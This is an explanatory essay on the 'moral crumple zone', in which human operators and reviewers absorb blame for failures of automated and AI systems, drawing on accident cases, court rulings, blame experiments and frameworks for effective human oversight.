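# Moral crumple zones and the strain of accountability without control in review roles

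## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over what the system did. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the research institute Data & Society, introduced the concept in work on pilots, nuclear plant operators and the safety drivers of self-driving cars. The term may also describe a growing kind of office job. Organisations that use software to make decisions about people often have a reviewer check, approve or override its output at the end of the process. The reviewer has accountability without control when she must answer for outcomes she could not understand, foresee or change.

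*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a human in a complex automated system who can end up absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. In a car, the crumple zone is the part of the body that collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects "the integrity of the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator". After an accident, the operator appears to be at fault and the technology still appears sound.

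The term applies when a person had limited control over what happened and other people blamed that person more than the control warranted. A pilot in full command who makes a mistake is not a moral crumple zone, even if the press coverage is harsh. Nor is an operator whom nobody blames. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had misfired, and blame went to the software and the manufacturer instead of to them. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a heavily publicised accident.

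### From autopilot lawsuits to a general concept

The idea began in legal history. To understand how liability might work for driverless cars, Elish and her colleague Tim Hwang looked at how it had worked for autopilot and cruise control, as Elish recalled in Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) described how automation took over more and more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot, a pattern they found counter-intuitive. US federal rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this.

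Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* brought the new term to general readers that summer, along with a blunter one, "liability sponges". Elish presented a full paper at the University of Miami in April 2016, and the journal article followed in 2019. She softened her wording over that time. In the conference abstract, which the University of Miami School of Law published as *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, she described the human as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. In the 2019 article, she wrote only that the human bears the brunt, not that this is intended.

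### Three Mile Island

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The automatic systems shut down the turbine and, within seconds, the reactor. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then failed to close, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system, which would have kept the accident small if the pumps had been left alone.

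The operators did not leave them alone, largely because of the control panel. A light showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and they took this to mean that the valve had shut. No instrument showed the water level over the reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so they switched off one emergency pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute, and the core overheated. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

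The crew did have some information, though it was bad. A written procedure treated 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as the sign of an open valve. Temperatures there reached 285°F, but the crew discounted the readings because a small leak often kept the pipe hot. The control panel also had a light for each of the two backup water lines, one of them hidden under a maintenance tag, although Elish writes that nothing in the control room showed that valves on those lines were closed.

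Newspapers quickly blamed the operators. Elish cites a *Los Angeles Times* front page from 11 April 1979, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error", and an Associated Press story that mentioned the control room's poor design only in its closing lines. That summer, according to Time's *Human error is to blame*, NRC staff investigators similarly concluded that the equipment and emergency procedures were adequate to have prevented the serious consequences if the operators had let them work.

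The official inquiry is a less clear example than Elish suggests. She quotes the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) as saying that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident, and she grants that the commissioners also found systemic problems. But just before that sentence, they had explained that "people-related" problems meant problems with the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants. They agreed that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but said that this did not explain the fundamental causes. Training was deficient and the procedures were confusing. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned of the same mistake, but no new instructions had followed. For these reasons, the President's Commission thought such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

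One commissioner's separate opinion fits Elish's pattern better. Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering, also acknowledged the poor training and the unheeded warnings, but he wrote that the accident, a partial meltdown, demonstrated that the equipment is effective.

### Air France 447

The second case is harder to judge. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In this type of aircraft the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. Normally the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the plane, which means tilting the wings so steeply against the airflow that they lose lift. That night ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode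 without stall protection.

The two co-pilots at the controls now had full authority over the aircraft but very little understanding of its state. One pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, which pilots correct by pushing the nose down. A synthetic voice called out "stall", but when the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action set off the alarm. The two sticks were not linked, so neither man could feel what the other was doing. The plane went from cruising height to the sea in about four and a half minutes, according to AeroSafety World (2012), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation.

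Elish concedes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but argues that automation had already weakened their skills. Skills decay when machines take over, and the two younger pilots had spent most of their hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and no certificate covers the handover itself. When the handover goes wrong, the pilot is therefore the only part that can officially have failed. Readers who do not count lost practice as a loss of control will find this a much weaker example than Three Mile Island.

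The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, states at the front that the investigation was not intended to apportion blame or liability. Its list of causes, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), begins with inconsistent airspeeds and goes on to "inappropriate control inputs". American news outlets led with the pilots. Elish shows that CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew of the icing fault in the airspeed sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

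The courts took far longer and reached a different conclusion. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's court of appeal, convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The judges listed the companies' faults in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). Airbus had underrated the danger of sensor failure, kept airlines poorly informed and given crews no message explaining what had gone wrong. Air France had trained its crews badly for this failure and had made too little of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The judges rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash, and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus,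 Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies announced appeals to France's highest court, so the conviction was not yet final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) pointed to the conflict with the earlier dismissal and acquittal.

The pilots died in the crash, so no court could try them. But the blame newspapers placed on them in 2012 did not hold in 2026. That fits Elish's point about timing and suggests that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, at least when prosecutors and families persist for 17 years.

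### By accident or by design

Elish holds that people end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally". It can happen without anyone intending it when regulators keep an old rule about the pilot in command, engineers certify the autopilot separately from the people who use it, and reporters reduce a long list of causes to the most vivid one. Because the structure of the system determines who is closest when it fails, she regards the concept as more than a new word for a scapegoat.

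Designers may have an incentive to create a moral crumple zone intentionally. The Quartz article argued that if courts must place responsibility on one side or the other, designers gain by giving a driver just enough control for every crash to count as the driver's fault. That is plausible, but neither of Elish's main cases contains evidence that anyone shaped the operators' jobs for this purpose. In the Paris case, the company pointed to the dead pilots' mistakes once it was on trial, but that doesn't show it had planned in advance to blame them.

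### Cause, blame and control

Much of the argument about both accidents confuses causing an outcome with deserving blame for it. A person helps to cause an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do, but they deserve blame only if they also fell short of what others could reasonably expect, given what they knew and were able to do. The operators at Three Mile Island helped to cause the meltdown, but that does not settle how much blame they deserve. A court can also find fault without proof that it caused the harm. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the French trial court in 2023 found errors of imprudence by Airbus and Air France but no indisputable causal link to the crash, while the appeal judges held that the companies' faults had contributed indirectly but certainly.

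Safety researchers distrust the search for a single culprit. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents arise from combinations of factors and can happen even when every part works as specified. They add that many current approaches to AI safety push responsibility down to front-line developers and end users.

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Control is the ability to understand, predict and influence what happens. To have control, a reviewer needs information, time and authority, which here means the recognised power to change or stop a decision without being penalised for it. The Air France pilots had authority but lacked information and time.

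Burnout is a response to chronic work stress, marked by exhaustion, mental distance from the job and reduced effectiveness. A pilot who faces the mismatch between accountability and control once, in an emergency, is unlikely to burn out from it, but a reviewer may face it every working day. The demand-control model of work stress gives a reason to expect strain in jobs with high demands and little freedom to decide how to meet them.

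A hypothetical caseworker in a benefits office signs off 120 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, which allows four minutes for each if she takes no breaks. She cannot see how the system reached them. She can approve a decision with just a signature, but she must justify every override in writing. If a justification takes twelve minutes, one override uses up the time for three other cases.

Suppose the system wrongly stops a claimant's payments and she signs. She has helped to cause the loss, because an override would have prevented it. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether anything she could see in four minutes would have revealed the error, and on what consequences she would have faced for acting on it. An auditor who opens the file a year later will find her signature but probably not the names of the people who built the system or set her quota.

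## Does blame really fall on the human operator?

Elish based her argument on accidents she selected, so the pattern she saw could come from her choice of cases. Psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments that change one fact about an invented crash or malpractice suit and measure where the blame goes. Courts have also dealt with real deaths involving partly automated cars. On this evidence, observers do put most of the blame on the human when a person and a machine share the driving and both fail. But they often blame the company too, and workers in one recent survey blamed it first.

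### Drivers who must take over at once

The experiment closest to Elish's definition comes from Delft University of Technology. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, recruited 250 licensed drivers online and had each of them read about one crash. In the story, a partially automated car has handled all the driving for a long time without trouble. It then meets a situation it cannot deal with and requests that the driver, Robyn, take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes. The five versions differed only in what Robyn was doing just before:

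- supervising the car with full attention
- looking for a new podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds
- wondering what to have for dinner for a few seconds
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans

The researchers varied Robyn's attention rather than telling participants how able Robyn was to prevent the crash, because earlier studies had shown that inattentive drivers take over slowly and badly. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. Finally, they rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash.

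Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to step in. The published regression coefficients imply an average ability rating of about 75 for the attentive driver and about 41 for the distracted ones. But participants who thought Robyn less able did not blame Robyn less. Each point of ability was associated with an estimated 0.07 points of responsibility, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants blamed distracted drivers somewhat more than the attentive one, and they blamed drivers whose minds wandered as much as those who deliberately looked at the screen. In the main statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Neither gap narrowed when Robyn was less able to step in.

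The title slightly overstates what the ratings show. Participants thought that an attentive Robyn could probably have avoided the crash, so they were blaming someone they believed had control. That expectation is unreasonable given the research on takeovers, which participants had not been shown. The distracted versions are better evidence for Elish's argument, because participants recognised that the driver's ability had dropped and still blamed the driver.

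The participants may have had reason to blame Robyn for getting distracted in the first place, whatever Robyn could have done in the last few seconds. Many commented that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known that it needed supervision. This argument fits the podcast better than the daydream, since nobody decides to let their mind wander, yet the ratings for the two kinds of distraction did not differ reliably. The participants also had little experience to draw on, as their median age was 25 and 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car. The comparison between short and long distraction is also questionable, because the driver in the printed summary of the long daydream is still inattentive for only "a few seconds".

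Observers do take some account of control. In earlier experiments that Beckers and colleagues review, people shifted responsibility from the driver to the car or its maker when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or override switch. Observers seem to care a good deal about whether a person had some means of stepping in, and much less about whether she could have used it in time. Applying this to offices is an inference, but it suggests that observers would probably still blame the caseworker with four minutes per file, because she has an override button.

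### When the driver and the car make the same mistake

Robyn's car did hand over control, so it is unclear whether people were judging comparable errors. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) made a cleaner comparison in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. They described cars with a main driver and a second driver who watches and is supposed to step in when the first one errs. Either role could go to a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver correctly stays in lane and the second driver wrongly swerves into a pedestrian, so only the second driver errs. In the other, the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the second driver does nothing, so both err.

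In the first of three experiments, 786 Americans rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers merged them.

| Main driver | Second driver | Who erred | Blame on the human | Blame on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Human | Human only | 86.9 | 16.2 |
| Human | Car | Car only | 19.3 | 83.9 |
| Car | Human | Both | 72.7 | 57.2 |
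| Human | Car | Both | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Human | Human | Both | 73.5 (main), 74.0 (second) | none involved |
| Car | Car | Both | none involved | 67.5 (main), 68.5 (second) |

When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine, but when both erred, they blamed the human more. They rated the two as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the difference.

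The rows with two humans complicate Elish's metaphor, which suggests that the human absorbs the machine's blame. A human supervisor scored 72.7 when the main driver was a machine and 74.0 when it was another person. These scores are practically the same, so sharing the car with a machine added nothing to the human's blame. The machine's score, however, was about 68 when machines filled both roles and 57 or less when a human shared the driving. The machine was blamed less without the human being blamed more, though the human still received more blame than the machine.

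The second experiment, with 779 people, included a fully autonomous car. When it failed to avoid a pedestrian, the car or its maker scored 75.6. The score was 59.5 when a human supervisor was on board and also failed to react. A manufacturer would therefore gain from putting a person in the seat, whether or not that person made anyone safer. Participants also gave the occupant of the fully autonomous car 32.6 points, although the occupant took no part in the driving. Some of this apparent blame without control may just be people's reluctance to score anyone at zero. Other participants, who read about an ordinary car, gave the car or its maker 36.3 points when only the human driver erred.

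The pattern disappeared in the third experiment, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The gap in blame between human and machine may therefore depend on both making an obvious mistake.

Awad and colleagues saw a real-world parallel in the first fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, in May 2016. Neither the driver nor the car braked for a lorry. The press reported a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence of this. The researchers predicted from this that juries would tend to let carmakers off when the driver had also made a mistake.

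### Radiologists before mock juries

A radiologist who reads scans alongside an AI works much more like a reviewer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

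With no AI in the brain-bleed story, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist. That share fell only slightly, to 50%, when an AI had also missed the bleed, but rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed.

Jurors were more lenient toward the reviewer when they learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. In cases where both the AI and the reviewer had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to one-third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. If he is right, how much blame a reviewer faces depends partly on whether the jury is told the AI's error rates, which the reviewer may not have.

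Blame also depended on how many times the radiologist read the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the same research group gave a similar case to 282 people. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A second reading takes time, and in many hospitals the employer decides whether radiologists get it.

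None of these radiologists was clearly a moral crumple zone. They could see the scan themselves, nothing in the stories stopped them from reading it properly, and a juror might fairly think a doctor careless for missing a bleed that an AI had pointed out. The experiments do show that disagreeing with an AI is risky for a person who turns out to be wrong.

That risk also exists for treatment decisions, though it is smaller. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor either accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They asked 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, along with 248 German physicians, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans on average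 rated accepting the advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. The German physicians' averages were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting were rated about equally. This matched an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia and colleagues, 2021).

Even the least popular decision scored above the middle of the scale in every group, although the patient came to harm each time. People do not automatically condemn the human who makes the final decision, at least when it is a matter of professional judgement.

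### Two deaths and what the courts did

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. She was looking down shortly before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show.

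The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn before the crash, and it rarely checked its safety drivers' behavior. The board gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

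Investigators attributed the crash to both Vasquez and Uber, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The case fits the part of Elish's definition about blame falling on the operator well, but it fits the part about limited control less well, because Vasquez could have looked up and braked.

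*Benavides v. Tesla* went differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

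In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash, which left the driver, McGee, with about twice the company's share (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The damages against Tesla were $42.6 million compensatory and $200 million punitive. McGee had already settled with the victims' side, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

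Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending there in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, has urged the court to vacate the verdict. It objects to legally requiring carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed. Failing that, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

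Awad and colleagues' prediction was half right in this case. The jurors held the human more responsible than the manufacturer, but they also punished the manufacturer heavily. Part of the contrast with Tempe probably comes from the type of case. Injured people suing for damages have a strong incentive to pursue the party with the most money, and their lawyers will look for faults in its product's design. A prosecutor has a much easier case against a person filmed looking away from the road.

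### Were the operators simply negligent?

Vasquez and McGee both looked away from the road while their cars were moving, so it is reasonable to doubt that a special concept is needed to explain why they were blamed. Tesla argued in court that McGee alone was at fault and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted by Carscoops. Elish's term is for people with limited control, and a driver who hunts for a phone at 62 mph has given up control he had.

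The usual reply is that the job itself causes the lapse. Beckers and colleagues review research showing that people supervise reliable automation badly even for short periods. When nothing happens, their minds wander or they pick up a phone, and they lose track of the road and what the car is doing. Regaining that awareness takes time, which a sudden failure does not allow. Even highly trained pilots struggle to monitor an autopilot for long stretches.

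This reply is sound, but it does not clear the driver. Many people will drift off during a long, uneventful shift, but each of them can still leave a phone alone, and letting your mind wander is much easier to excuse than watching a television show. The company also bears some responsibility because the drift is predictable. It can put two people in the car, shorten their shifts or check whether they are watching the road. Uber had used two people and stopped. The Miami jury seems to have reasoned this way about Tesla, since Autoblog reports that the jury found the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make driver inattention possible.

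A negligent operator may therefore deserve some blame and still be in a moral crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to the people who designed her job. Vasquez is a better example of this than McGee, because Uber set up her job and faced no charge. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether observers would divide blame differently if they knew about the research on monitoring, but the radiology result on error rates suggests that some would.

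### When people blame the company or the AI

The clearest contrary result comes from TRADESAFE, an American safety equipment seller, which polled 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing and similar trades in September 2026. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that the survey included a randomised scenario about a safety procedure containing a mistake. Some respondents read that a person had written the procedure, some that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, and some that nobody had reviewed the AI's draft.

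When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed the company's leaders and another 28% blamed the safety department. Only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. On a simple reading of Elish, that employee would have received much more of the blame as the nearest human.

But in the unreviewed version, nobody had told the employee to check the draft, so the employee had no duty of review for respondents to hold against them. The reviewed version is more relevant to review jobs, and there the combined share of blame for leaders and the safety department fell from 56% to 39%. It was 49% when a person had written the procedure. Tilo does not report whether the missing 17 points went to the reviewer, the AI or nobody in particular. As with the self-driving car that had a human supervisor, adding a human check took blame off the organisation.

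There are other reasons to treat the survey with some caution. Its respondents were workers judging a workplace much like their own, and they may be more willing than a jury to blame management. TRADESAFE also has a commercial interest in companies taking safety procedures seriously. Its vice president, Herbert Post, told Tilo that a safety procedure needs a named person who signs it off and answers for it, because otherwise "the AI got it wrong" becomes the default answer. Such a person would close a gap in accountability, but without the time and authority to correct the draft, she would be in the position that Elish describes.

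People do sometimes blame the AI. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, reversed Elish's idea. Their participants, 113 students according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*, exchanged messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and steered the conversation towards agreement or failure. Half of the conditions used an ordinary messaging app, and the others used Google Allo, which offered AI-generated replies that a user could send with one tap. When a conversation on Allo went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to their partner.

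This shows that a machine can draw blame away from a person, but the setting is very different from a review job. A failed chat does little harm, and the partner had no duty to check the suggested replies. Participants seem to have seen the AI as pressuring the partner to say things, whereas a reviewer's job is to resist such pressure. Blaming software also has limited consequences because nobody can dismiss it or put it on probation, so a hospital or court that wants someone to answer for a decision will still look for a person.

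### Are reviewers there to take the blame?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, thinks that this is what many reviewers are for. He calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur", and these reviewers "reverse centaurs" because they assist the machine. In his newsletter, Pluralistic (2024), he argued that an AI that helped radiologists would make them slower, because they would have more to check, and would therefore cost hospitals money. He thinks AI companies are instead selling hospitals a machine that reads the scans, with a radiologist attached.

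He made the point about blame most bluntly in a lecture at the University of Washington in December 2025. He argued that because the radiologist signs the diagnosis, a tumour that the AI misses becomes her fault. Her real job, in a line quoted in *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026), is "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

Doctorow's most detailed example is a freelance writer who produced a long summer reading guide full of lists. Doing it properly would have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers, so the workload and schedule made it impossible for one person to do well. In Pluralistic, Doctorow concludes that the freelancer was there as an "accountability sink" (Dan Davies's phrase) for the AI that wrote it. Blodgett, who has spent many years in the software industry, recognises the arrangement from before AI, when a boss would hire one person to answer for the poor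 work of a group of cheap offshore developers.

These examples support the claim that someone whose name is on a result, but who has too much work to check it properly, will probably be blamed when it is wrong. The experiments also show that having a human in the loop can reduce the blame placed on the machine and its maker, so an employer could well benefit from the arrangement.

Doctorow does not give enough support for his claim about purpose. An employer who only wanted to save money would create the same job by replacing several people with one low-paid person, who would then get the blame even if nobody had planned it. Doctorow also writes that nobody knows whether the writer's boss told him to use AI. Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, likes the point about blame but explains it differently. In his account, automation advances until it needs people "just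 a little bit", and they get the blame for the small part they still do.

Doctorow has not always named the reviewer as the one who takes the blame. In the 2024 piece he also warned that bosses who don't care about correcting AI errors could use the human check as cover and shift the blame to "an unpunishable AI". Both accounts can hold if the employer only cares about shifting the blame elsewhere, but then the reviewer is only one of several possible targets. Blaming a human operator also doesn't always protect the company. Tesla lost a $243 million verdict even though the driver was plainly at fault.

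Internal evidence could settle whether a particular company wants its reviewers to catch errors or only to provide a signature. Only an employer who wants errors caught has a reason to measure how many its reviewers catch and to give them more time when they miss too many. Uber could have checked how its safety drivers behaved but seldom did, which fits ordinary neglect as well as it fits Doctorow's suspicion.

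## How much control does a reviewer have?

An employer may sincerely want its reviewers to catch errors and still give them a job in which they can't. Control has several parts, and a person can have one without the others. The Air France pilots, for example, had authority without information. Checking each part separately helps show how much control a reviewer has.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

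Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who oversees an AI system can actually reduce the risks it creates. They conclude that she needs all of the following:

- causal power: her actions can change what the system does, or at least what happens as a result
- epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it
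- self-control: she is able to choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody takes into account. But they count an unattractive option as a real one. By that standard the benefits caseworker has causal power, because her override works even though it uses up the time for three other cases. This seems too lenient for review jobs, because a severe enough penalty can stop overrides as surely as a broken button. It makes more sense to ask whether she can override without a penalty.

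Epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge. Self-control depends on more than character, since a person can lose it through lack of sleep or because the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Too little time weakens the conditions for control, though time is not a separate condition. A reviewer with a few seconds per case may not learn enough to spot a problem, and if the override is available only for a split second, she may not manage to press it.

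The rules of a job can also affect what a reviewer intends to do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. So a reviewer who wants to do the job well but lacks any of these three conditions for responsibility is not morally responsible for the harm she fails to prevent. This makes Elish's idea more precise, since a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame although she lacked the power, knowledge or self-control that would have made her responsible. Sterz and colleagues warn against using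 their definition as a model for legal responsibility, which varies between legal systems.

The conditions also do not specify how much of each is enough, because the answer differs from one task to another. That is reasonable, but it means the conditions alone cannot establish whether four minutes per file is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions with research on job design. It relates self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, which is close to what the demand-control model calls decision latitude.

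### Signs of a rubber stamp

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) offers more practical tests. It examines companies and public bodies that avoid the rules for fully automated decisions by adding a person. Wagner calls the system "quasi-automated" if that person approves the output without judging it independently. He proposes seven things to check.

| What to check | What suggests quasi-automation |
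|---|---|
| Time | The reviewer has little time for each decision |
| Qualifications | She lacks the skills that the task requires |
| Liability | She faces heavy legal liability if the system fails |
| Support | She gets little psychological or other help with demanding work |
| Adaptation | She has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving her |
| Information | She cannot see everything relevant to the decision |
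| Agency | She lacks the authority to change decisions, or hardly ever changes one |

Wagner took the wording about authority from European data protection regulators, whose guidance also calls for competence. The caseworker clearly lacks the information she needs, since she cannot see how the system reached its decisions. It is doubtful whether she has enough time or agency.

He developed the criteria from three kinds of work, including driving partly automated cars and moderating content for Facebook. Drivers of these cars need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is far too long in most emergencies. Facebook's moderators had only a few seconds for each item, earned low wages, and worked under a second algorithm that checked their decisions for consistency.

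In the remaining case, software scores airline passengers using booking records and social media, and police officers nominally decide whom to search. Wagner argues that in practice the officers follow every lead, partly because the police use the searches to test whether the software is right. An officer who is personally liable for a mistaken search may therefore have had no real choice about making it. The software's developers face no comparable liability.

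The evidence for this case is fairly thin. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an average of 12 seconds for an EU border guard to judge a traveller, but that figure is for ordinary passport checks. He infers that officers would not get much longer to assess a lead from the software.

Surgeons have both heavy liability and plenty of control, so heavy liability alone does not show that a reviewer lacks control. It matters only when the reviewer also appears to lack control by the other criteria, and then it suggests that the employer may want someone to hold liable. A reviewer who almost never overrides the system may be rubber-stamping its decisions, or the system may almost always be right. To find out which, the employer would have to recheck a sample of cases independently and count how many of the system's errors the reviewer caught.

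The EU's data protection supervisor also concluded that adding a human does not guarantee better outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

### Explaining someone else's refusal

Some workers must answer for decisions they had no authority to make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who used decision software at work (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management). Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system by the worker. The researchers asked who made each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong. They found AI in three roles.

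In healthcare, the software assisted doctors by suggesting diagnoses or marking suspicious areas on a scan. The doctors made the final decision and were accountable for it. Their main complaint was a lack of information. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when its advice was less reliable because the scan was of poor quality or differed from its training data.

In finance, the AI was an arbiter. Automated underwriting software approved or refused loan applications, and bank staff told customers the result. One banker said of customers who were refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the customer was that he didn't know why. Part of his job was to teach customers how to improve their chances, but the software sometimes returned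 little more than "no" or "refer with caution".

Two branch managers described refusals they thought were mistaken. Some customers had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, and in the managers' experience this kind of bankruptcy was a poor predictor of whether someone would repay. The software gave the managers few ways to record such circumstances or change the result, but they still had to defend decisions they could not fully understand.

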